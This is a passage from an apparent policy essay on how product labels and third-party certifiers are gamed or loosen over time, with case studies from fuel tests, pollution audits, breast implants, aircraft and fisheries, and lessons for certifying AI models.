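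Houde found that most models either just met the legal minimum for efficiency or just qualified for the seal. Few went much further, except after the government had announced a stricter requirement. Each manufacturer tended to sell both kinds, so the split was not between greener and less green companies.

The government usually gave manufacturers a year's notice before changing the requirement for the seal, and they began to introduce models that met the new requirement within that year. At one large retailer, 1,193 of the 2,752 refrigerator models on sale in 2008 lost the seal that April, although the refrigerators themselves had not changed.

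The reward for passing was fairly small. Houde used the 2008 change and two other comparisons to estimate that the seal raised a refrigerator's price by 1% to 6%, or $15 to $90 on a $1,500 model.

A seal can also draw buyers away from better information. American refrigerators already carry a compulsory label that estimates their running costs. *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) found that the simpler seal may help some buyers pay attention to energy use, but may lead others to stop reading the more accurate label. When fewer buyers read that label, manufacturers have less reason to make refrigerators more efficient than the seal requires.

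A refrigerator that just qualifies for the seal does use less electricity, so this is not gaming in the strict sense. In Houde's data, models that met the 2004 requirement used 12% less than models that never earned the seal, and those that met the 2008 requirement used 18% less, although the certified models were slightly larger. But manufacturers make no further improvement until the requirement changes.

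Manufacturers reported these figures themselves, however, and Houde did not remeasure the refrigerators. In 2010 a few models lost the seal because a faulty testing procedure had led their manufacturers to underestimate electricity use. When many products have reported results just above a limit, some manufacturers may have improved their products and others may have chosen a measurement method that gave a favourable result. The reported figures alone can't show how many did each.

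### When a gamed label is better than none

People who defend imperfect labels can cite crash tests, because carmakers did improve the driver's side, even if they left the passenger's side until later. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020 and finds that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. IIHS was evaluating its own programme, and safer drivers may choose safer cars, though the comparison adjusts for driver demographics and vehicle type and weight. It also includes many frontal crashes that the test does not imitate, so the benefit is probably larger in the crashes it does imitate.

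Gamed labels can also rank products correctly even if every number on them is wrong. Reynaert and Sallee found that the gap between official and actual fuel use grew by a similar amount across most models, so the spread between models hardly changed. If two cars have official figures of 4 and 5 litres per 100 km and both really use 50% more, they use 6 and 7.5. A buyer who chose the first car for its lower fuel use would be right, but would spend more on fuel than expected.

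The ranking fails when some producers can exploit the test more than others. A plug-in hybrid rated at 30 grams that emits five times as much (150 grams) is dirtier than an ordinary hybrid rated at 110 grams that emits 19% more (131 grams). A nursing home that hides falls looks safer than one that reports them. In such cases a label may steer buyers to the worse product, which would not happen if there were no label.

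Apple's privacy labels gave users some information about tracking, but far less than the wording implied. About 80% of apps that claimed to collect no data contained tracking software, compared with about 93% of apps that admitted to collecting some.

Reynaert and Sallee find that gaming can leave buyers better off. When the law sets a demanding target, gaming is cheaper than meeting it honestly, and carmakers pass on part of the saving through lower prices. In the simulations, buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost by being misled about fuel use. But the calculation leaves out the damage from extra carbon emissions, which was the reason for the target. Without a target, gaming leaves buyers worse off, because they pay more for an improvement that doesn't exist. A voluntary AI label would put buyers in the same position. If a law required a certain grade, the losses from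 gaming would fall on the people whom unsafe models harm.

Light cigarettes are the clearest case of a label that was worse than none, because it discouraged smokers from quitting. A 2001 review by the US National Cancer Institute found that many had switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting. An AI safety label could do similar harm if it led a hospital to drop its own checks on a model. But a slightly inflated grade would do little damage to a buyer who used it only to choose between two similar models.

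### Conditions that recur

Four conditions appear repeatedly in these cases, though rarely all together. The table shows my reading of each case.

| Case | Fixed, public test | Producers supply or pay for results | High stakes at a limit | Few outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European fuel use | Yes | Yes | From 2007 | Until 2021 |
| Volkswagen diesels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver-side crash test | Yes | No | Moderate | For passengers |
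| Light cigarettes | Yes | In part | No | Yes |
| Nursing-home stars | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| App privacy labels | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| ENERGY STAR refrigerators | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Until 2010 |

When a test is fixed and public, producers can see what to improve and what they can ignore. Replacing the test can help a great deal, as Europe's new driving test did, but producers then start to learn the new one. For example, a company could practise on ImpactBench's published scenarios. A certifier could publish the method but use new, unpublished scenarios in each round.

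Self-reporting allows both fraud and honest error. California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that American carmakers themselves certify that their cars will meet the emissions standards. But gaming doesn't require self-reporting, since IIHS ran its own crash tests and carmakers still neglected the passenger's side.

The best evidence about high stakes comes from European fuel use tests, because the test stayed the same while the reward for a good result rose sharply. An AI label might therefore look reliable in a pilot, when little depends on it, and become much less reliable once governments or insurers require a certain grade. The privacy labels show that labels can be inaccurate even when the stakes are low, at least when nobody checks them.

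Rare checks are the most common condition in these cases, partly because of how people discover gaming. A case becomes known only after someone measures the product again and finds a gap, and labels that pass such a check attract less attention. We therefore can't tell from these cases what share of labels producers game. The second measurement also has to differ from the first, because repeating the official test would have confirmed the label each time. Road tests exposed Volkswagen, hospital bills exposed unreported falls, and a crash test on the opposite side of the car exposed the RAV4.

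## How the way certifiers are paid changes their verdicts

Measuring a product again can also show whether its certifier reports truthfully. Researchers used this method to check pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat after changing how some of them were paid.

### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

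The system had safeguards on paper. For example, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the visits and laboratory work cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

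Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the usual system and made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
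- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. These second measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

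Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% did. The table shows the share of particulate readings that fell just within the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| System | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
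|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Chilean cereals clustered just below the sugar limit because producers changed their recipes. In Gujarat, most of the clustering of plants just below the pollution limit appeared only in auditors' reports. Auditors even reported readings just under the limit for some plants that polluted far less, probably because making up a figure was cheaper than measuring.

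Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system reported 84% of readings as within the limit, compared with 56% in the back-checks. The reforms cut this gap of about 29 percentage points by roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants audited under the reformed system. The improvement therefore came from auditors changing their behaviour rather than from better auditors replacing worse ones.

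About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came mostly from waste water and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It ordered closures or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases over ten times the limit. Accurate audits led plants to clean up when the regulator was likely to punish them, and an accurate AI label would similarly need someone to act on a bad result.

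The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated fall, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues give evidence that the extreme readings are genuine.

### Which change mattered most

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one alone. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would do little by themselves. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could accept higher pay without doing better audits. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, which would work against the effect of back-checks.

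Bonuses for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, while the other plants showed no jump. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate, but the researchers didn't randomize the timing, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

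Duflo and colleagues estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

Back-checks also work best when two honest people measuring the same thing get similar answers. That is roughly the case when they measure dust in a chimney, but less so for some AI behaviours. For example, ImpactBench's outside experts often disagreed about whether a model had properly supported a learner's reasoning. Paying AI certifiers to match a back-check on such a question could reward them for guessing the checker's opinion.

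### Garages that compete to pass cars

In New York State, private garages run the compulsory car emissions test, and owners choose which garage to use. The state fixes the price of the test, but garages can still compete for customers by passing more cars. They have a reason to do so, because a loyal customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

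The study compared 28 million tests at 11,423 garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, about 700 out of 10,000 would fail, and one more nearby rival would let about seven of those through.

The main rival explanation is that garages cluster in places where cars are in better condition. Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, and the effect did not shrink. They also checked whether it appeared where garages had most to gain from leniency:

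- Some garages test only their own organization's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Nearby rivals didn't raise their pass rates.
- Rivals had a clear effect on cars from model years 1996 to 2000, for which the rules make it easier to hide a fault by clearing the car's computer before the test. They had almost none on newer cars.
- New garages, which still had to win customers, responded more strongly than established ones.
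- Rivals made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

Differences in the condition of cars can't easily explain all four patterns. But nobody retested the cars, so the evidence of cheating is indirect. The main figures count only rivals within two blocks. When Bennett and colleagues widened the radius to as much as a mile, the effect of each additional rival shrank but didn't disappear.

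Competition doesn't always have this effect. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in an economic model that markets with many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specializing. AI certifiers might specialize too, for example with one concentrating on medical uses and another on hacking risks.

### Who pays for a factory audit, and who carries it out

Many international brands require their suppliers to follow codes of conduct on working conditions, and rely on private auditors to check the factories. Either the brand or the supplier may pay for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one large firm conducted in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid.

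Audit teams also reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. Who pays is therefore only one of several influences on a verdict, and an independent auditor can still miss a problem through lack of skill.

However, the factories may have differed. A supplier that pays for its own audit may have less to hide, and one being audited a second time may have fixed the problems found in the first audit. Without back-checks, a low count of violations could mean a good factory or a poor audit. Differences between factories do not explain the finding on training as easily, unless the firm sent its best-trained people to the most suspect factories.

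Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look for the same problems as before and may come to see things as the managers do. A bad audit can have severe consequences. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors certified its working conditions. Some were trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibited.

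Bringing in new auditors also has a drawback, since they have to learn how the client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor could stay with a client for more than a year if this takes a lot of effort. That might suit AI companies, whose systems can take an outsider a long time to understand.

### A third credit-rating agency

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers pay for the grades. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, and many policymakers hoped more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* by studying the growth of a third agency, Fitch.

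In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its growth varied by industry. Its average share in real estate rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s, while in most of the transport sector it rose only from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare changes across industries.

As Fitch's share of an industry grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched the market's view of the bonds less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting which firms would default. In one version of the analysis, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely as those it rated investment grade to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

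Accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, so the problem seems to have been with the ratings rather than with default already being hard to predict there. Shopping for favourable ratings is also an unlikely cause, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every bond that Fitch did.

Still, Fitch's growth was not random, and the industries may have differed in ways these checks missed, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat experiment. But it suggests that more competition can make verdicts worse even when many of their users are professional investors.

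### Seals that attract worse firms

A lenient certifier also affects which firms apply. TRUSTe awarded websites a privacy seal to display to reassure visitors. It charged up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing when it refused a site. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on test computers to look for spyware. The table includes BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter checks.

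| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy, according to SiteAdvisor |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. The TRUSTe seal was more common on untrustworthy sites, appearing on about 38 in every 10,000, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones.

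A seal with weak checks can attract untrustworthy sites more than trustworthy ones, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year. A famous shop doesn't apply because its customers already trust it, so it would gain only $2,000 from the seal. An unknown site that secretly sells its visitors' email addresses would gain $20,000, because the seal persuades wary people to sign up. That site buys the seal if the certifier barely checks, but it wouldn't apply if it had to give up address sales worth $30,000. A little-known AI developer with an unsafe model could have a similar reason to seek an easy seal.

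TRUSTe relied largely on sites' descriptions of their own practices. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any site to change anything in response. BBBOnLine checked applicants more closely, but it was slow, issued only 631 privacy seals and later closed the programme to new applicants. Its better result is uncertain because it is based on only three untrustworthy sites.

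Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, because sites with the TRUSTe seal might be more complex and so have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Among these sites, the association between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy, and that some of the sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's rules allowed some of the behaviour SiteAdvisor penalized, such as sending hundreds of emails a week, so the results don't show that certified sites were breaking those rules. They do suggest that the seal was a poor guide to the things many visitors cared about.

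Visitors may be slow to stop trusting such a seal. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and their good name could benefit later applicants. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures cover all TRUSTe members, so the 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4% for popular sites. Edelman had no records of how the sites used to behave and assumed that they hadn't changed.

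### When reputation keeps certifiers honest

Certifiers often reply that they need to protect their good name. According to an analyst Becker and Milbourn quote, S&P claimed in 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues". Whether this is true depends on how much future income the certifier expects and how likely it is to be caught giving too favourable a verdict.

Suppose a certifier can earn $2 million by inflating a verdict, with a 50% chance of exposure. If exposure would cost it $10 million in future profits, the expected loss is $5 million, so it does better by staying honest. If competition has already cut those future profits to $3 million, the expected loss is only $1.5 million and inflating pays. Becker and Milbourn suggest that Fitch's growth may have weakened the older credit rating agencies' concern for their reputations in this way. Inflated credit ratings are also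 slow to be exposed, because defaults are rare and may come years after a rating.

According to Duflo and colleagues, recent American history suggests that even markets with very few certifiers need oversight to keep reporting reliable.

The Gujarat market offers some evidence that a reputation for honesty can be profitable. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen for themselves. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the back-checks found, though the difference was statistically significant for only seven. A few were close to accurate.

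An audit firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, but with only 17 firms this could be chance. The difference was clearer for clients, with those of the more accurate firms facing 22% fewer costly penalties, such as orders to close. This difference remained after allowing for how much pollution the regulator had previously found at each plant.

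The head of the regulator said the agency knew which auditors were good. Duflo and colleagues conclude that cleaner plants probably hired accurate auditors to convince the regulator that they were clean. Dirtier plants had a reason to prefer lenient auditors, who were available in the same market.

An honest reputation was valuable in Gujarat because the regulator could tell auditors apart and could punish plants. Visitors to sites certified by TRUSTe could do neither. Someone who received junk mail might not know which site had passed on the address, let alone how often TRUSTe had certified such sites. In New York, car owners had a reason to seek out a garage known for leniency. Publishing back-check results for each AI certifier would show large buyers and regulators which ones to believe, but it would also show AI companies which ones were lenient. The companies would be less able to use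 that information if someone else chose the certifier.

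## How certification bodies have changed over time

The studies of auditors and garages cover a few years at most. Over decades, a certifier can also loosen its standards or checks through small changes that seem reasonable at the time, while its label stays the same. Histories are often the only record of this certification drift. As with gaming, these histories over-represent famous failures, so they can show how drift happens but not how often it does.

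### ENERGY STAR and the petrol-powered alarm clock

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced ENERGY STAR in 1992 for computers and monitors. Manufacturers tested their own products, sent in the results and applied the label. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 models in over 60 categories. Federal agencies often had to buy labelled products, and Congress had provided almost $300 million for rebates on labelled appliances. For most products, though, manufacturers could still apply the label without anyone outside the company confirming their test results.

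*Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a covert test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Investigators invented four companies, with little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became ENERGY STAR partners within two weeks and could download the logo before they had an approved product. The investigators then applied for labels for 20 products that did not exist. The programme approved 15, rejected two and did not respond to three applications.

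One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It had gone through an automated system, which the EPA had built to save on administration and which alerted staff only to unusual figures. The clock's energy figures were plausible, so probably nobody read the description. Officials did query a dehumidifier that the fake company claimed was 20% more efficient than any rival, but approved it when the company confirmed the figure by email.

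Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials rejected a fan after finding that the outside tester had never seen it, and they rejected a light bulb because it had no certificate from a designated laboratory. But they approved an air cleaner without asking the laboratory whether the product met the required safety standard. The fourth product was among those that got no answer. An outside test is therefore little protection if the certifier doesn't contact the tester.

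GAO's covert test didn't show that real labelled products wasted energy. The EPA also relied on tests after sale and complaints from rival manufacturers, which GAO did not examine. One official argued that the fake products posed no problem for consumers because they didn't exist, according to Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble*. But real companies had found two of the fake companies on the programme's partner list and tried to order from them. The EPA's inspector general had also reported in 2007 that there was no evidence self-certification worked.

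The checks don't seem to have loosened much since 1992. The main change was that far more money had come to depend on them.

The EPA quickly ended automated approval and stopped giving companies the logo before approving their products, according to Hospitality Design's *Government Makes Changes to Energy Star*. From 2011, products had to pass a test in an EPA-recognized laboratory, and a separate certifier had to review the results, according to an Energy Star presentation. Certifiers also had to retest at least 10% of certified models. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* reports that manufacturers could still use their own laboratories if an outsider witnessed or supervised the test.

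The stricter system cost more, and some manufacturers told GAO in 2011 that they were considering reducing their participation. Managers of a voluntary label have a reason not to check members properly, because doing so can drive some of them away.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

A company that sells a higher-risk medical device in the European Union must hire a notified body, a private certifier that a government has authorized to check such devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants. TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary carried out most of the audits.

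TÜV visited the implant maker PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without reporting a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. From late 2002, PIP had been filling implants with a cheap, undeclared gel. The French medicines regulator discovered this during an inspection in March 2010, after the implants had begun to rupture unusually often. PIP had sold almost a million implants worldwide, and by one estimate there were 400,000 victims.

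PIP's records had contained the evidence. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that auditors had looked at PIP's orders for raw materials, which included too little of the approved gel from 2002 onwards and none in 2004. Auditors had also recorded repeated faults in sterilization and complaint handling, but had played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. Over the years the French subsidiary had grown closer to PIP. It managed the commercial relationship and set PIP's certification fee.

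TÜV has a serious defence. TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to check PIP's procedures rather than the finished implants, and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. Criminal courts recognized TÜV as a victim of the fraud. TÜV also argued that an ordinary audit would not reveal the missing gel, because PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier. An auditor would have had to separate out one gel and compare it with production and existing stocks.

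Courts disagreed for a decade about how much a certifier should have noticed. Medical Xpress's *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports the first reversal, and TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) describes two conflicting rulings from the same year.

| Date | Court | Ruling on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Lower French court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeals court | Not liable |
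| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | No general duty to make surprise visits, but a duty to act on signs of a problem |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling overturned |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeals court | Not liable |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeals court | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeals court | Liable from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Liability upheld, Versailles ruling overturned |

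Under the 2018 ruling, the auditors should have investigated further because they had reported checking the raw-material records, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains. The Aix judges who found TÜV liable in 2021 called the shortage of gel an "obvious discrepancy" and ordered payments to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

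The 2023 rulings did not settle when TÜV's liability began. The Cour de cassation rejected the Paris court's date of September 2006 because the purchase records were already suspicious in 2004. In a companion case, it rejected a start date of April 2001 because the fraud had not yet begun. It sent these questions to an appeals court in Lyon.

After the scandal, the EU required notified bodies to make surprise visits to manufacturers, and its 2017 regulation set a minimum of one visit every five years. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing these visits only for a specific cause, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Most certificates would also no longer expire after five years, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. The Commission expects the whole package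 to save €3.3 billion a year.

In July 2026, TÜV-Verband, the German association of TÜV certifiers, warned in its statement *Medizinprodukte* that many faults would come to light only after someone became suspicious or got hurt. The association also warned about certifiers' finances, so it has its own interest in more audits. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, replies that certifiers can still make surprise visits where needed. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

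The PIP case supports the certifiers' side of this argument, because routine surprise visits don't depend on auditors becoming suspicious first. TÜV had cause for a surprise visit by November 2004, but its auditors either didn't recognize it or didn't act on it.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do part of the work of certifying aircraft. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, and they reported directly to it. Rules from 2005 allowed a manufacturer to choose and manage them through its own unit, and Boeing set up such a unit in 2009.

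The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A panel of international regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. By then, two crashes had killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

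A congressional investigation published in 2020 quoted an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

But delegation alone can't explain the crashes, because flying became much safer over the decades when the FAA relied on it. The agency's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. In 2020, an expert committee appointed by the US transport department judged the overall system effective. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the engineers individually, and created penalties for managers who interfere with them.

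In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. It let Boeing start issuing some of these certificates again in September 2025.

### A fish label that wanted to grow

The conservation group WWF and the food company Unilever founded the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) in 1997 to certify sustainable wild-caught fish. A fishery pays an independent certifier, which assesses it against the MSC's standard and decides whether to certify it. The MSC earns most of its income from royalties on labelled products, typically about 0.5% of their wholesale value. If labelled fish from one fishery sells for $200 million a year wholesale, a certifier's refusal of that fishery would cost the MSC about $1 million a year.

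To earn the Marine Stewardship Council's label, a fishery must score at least 60 out of 100 on every indicator and average at least 80 on each of three principles. If it scores between 60 and 80 on an indicator, it can still get the label by agreeing to improve. Jennifer Jacquet, Daniel Pauly and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2010 that certifiers had a financial reason to interpret the standard generously. Demand was also growing fast, because Walmart had pledged in 2006 to sell only certified wild fish. In 2013, Claire Christian and colleagues reviewed 19 formal objections to certifications and found that only one had prevented a fishery from getting the label.

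Rainer Froese and Alexander Proelss reported in 2012 that, among certified fish stocks with enough data, 31% were overfished and still being fished too heavily. MSC scientists replied that this figure depended on an unusually strict definition of "overfished". Suppose a stock can sustain its largest catch when it totals 100,000 tonnes, and regulators consider it in danger below 50,000. At 80,000 tonnes, it is overfished by the critics' definition but not by the one the MSC defended.

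A 2012 study, co-written by MSC staff, found that 74% of certified fisheries had stocks above the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, compared with 44% of uncertified ones. The label therefore seems to pick out better fisheries on average, even if some fall short of what shoppers imagine.

The critics' stronger case is that certifiers interpreted the MSC standard generously from early on. None of this evidence shows that the standard itself has become looser over time, and the MSC has added requirements in later versions, including stricter rules against cutting the fins off sharks at sea.

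### A security label that struggled to start

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary security seal for internet-connected devices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the programme in March 2024, and the White House launched it in January 2025. UL Solutions, the company behind the UL mark, was to be its lead administrator. In June 2025 the FCC's new chairman confirmed an investigation into UL's ties to China, where it has laboratories. UL gave up the role that December. At the end of 2025, the programme had no lead administrator and no labelled products.

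Singapore started a similar scheme in 2020 and labelled more than 200 products in about two years. It made the basic level compulsory for Wi-Fi routers, which gave manufacturers a reason to apply before shoppers had heard of the label. Manufacturers may get a similar reason to apply to the American programme, because a 2025 executive order kept a plan to require, from January 2027, the mark on consumer devices that federal agencies buy.

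### Why kosher certification improved

Some certifiers have become stricter. Timothy Lytton's *Kosher* (2013), a history of kosher certification in the United States, describes widespread fraud in the early twentieth century. Slaughterhouses and butchers often paid rabbis directly for supervision, rival rabbis undercut one another, and shops sold large amounts of non-kosher meat as kosher. By the time Lytton wrote, more than 300 private certifiers served over 12 million American consumers, only 8% of whom were religious Jews.

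Food companies still pay for certification, so payment by producers doesn't always make a label unreliable. But the large agencies pay the inspectors, so inspectors depend less on the factories they visit. Many inspectors also share the religious commitment of the strictest customers, who are a small part of the market but watch closely and tell one another when they suspect a lapse.

Certifiers also depend on one another. An agency that certifies a frozen pizza as kosher may rely on a second agency's approval of the cheese and a third's approval of the flavourings. If the cheese isn't kosher, neither is the pizza, so each agency has a reason to watch the others. AI certifiers could come to depend on one another in the same way if the certifier of a medical app had to rely on another certifier's verdict on the underlying model.

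Lytton's evidence is historical, and nobody has retested a random sample of kosher food to measure the error rate. Fraud still occurs. In 2013, a private investigator filmed a kosher meat seller in Los Angeles bringing in unapproved meat while the supervisor was away.

### Laboratories that insurers paid for

UL began in 1894 as a small laboratory in Chicago that insurers funded to test electrical products. Insurers had a direct interest in strict tests because they paid for fire damage. Suppose approving a dangerous lamp earned a $5,000 fee but caused one extra fire in every 1,000 homes that used it. An insurer with 10,000 customers who bought the lamp would pay for ten extra fires. If each fire cost $50,000, the insurer would lose $500,000, a hundred times the fee.

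Manufacturers' fees gradually replaced the insurers' funding of UL, and the insurers ended their sponsorship in 1968. UL still sends inspectors to factories unannounced, typically four times a year, to check that products match the tested sample. It has since become more commercial, and UL Solutions has been publicly traded since 2024. It is too early to know whether this will affect its verdicts.

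FM Approvals, which tests sprinklers and other fire equipment, still belongs to an insurer. If it approves a bad sprinkler, its parent company may have to pay for the damage.

UL has had failures too, despite its funding from insurers and its visits to factories. In 1980 the owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a maker of circuit breakers, disclosed that the company had obtained UL approvals by deception.

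### How certifiers drift

Growth is one common reason certification bodies become less strict. ENERGY STAR took on dozens of product categories without adding enough staff or tests, and it automated approvals to save money. Large retailers promised to sell fish certified by the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which increased demand faster than many fisheries could improve. Managers who report the number of labels awarded as a measure of success will find it hard to refuse applicants.

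A certifier may also come to depend on a few clients, even when its total income is large. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million in 2000 from Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud destroyed both firms. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the most important client of the Houston office that audited it. A certifier for the most advanced AI models could have only a handful of large clients, and losing one might threaten its business.

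Delegation can also leave the checking to people with closer ties to the producer. TÜV's French subsidiary both audited PIP and managed the relationship with it, and Boeing supervised the engineers who checked its aircraft for the FAA. An AI company's staff will often understand its models better than any outsider, so a certifier will be tempted to rely on the company's tests in the same way.

Delegation can erode the certifier's own expertise. FAA staff who don't follow a design closely are less able to notice when an important detail changes. In the PIP case, the Paris appeals court criticized auditors for not having the implants' design file, which might explain why they knew so little about the gel.

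Rivalry between labels also puts pressure on certification bodies. Fair Trade USA left the international Fairtrade system at the end of 2011 so that it could certify coffee from large plantations, which the international rules excluded. It said hired workers deserved the benefits of fair trade as much as small farmers did. Critics said it was diluting the standard to sell more coffee. Both may be right, but a coffee company that disliked one set of rules could now choose the other and still print "fair trade" on the bag.

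There were often signs of these problems years before the public learned of them. The inspector general criticized ENERGY STAR three years before the covert test, Boeing's staff survey came two years before the first crash, and PIP's missing gel was in its records for more than five years. But such warnings are easier to recognize afterwards. Many certifiers that never had a scandal have probably also received critical audits and unhappy staff surveys, and nobody has counted how often these lead to failure.

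## What experiments show about AI labels and their readers

A lax certifier does more damage when people believe its label without question. Several research teams have tested how people respond to labels, seals and cards for AI systems. Most used fictional systems and hypothetical stakes, since few labelled models are on sale.

### Seals shown to consumers

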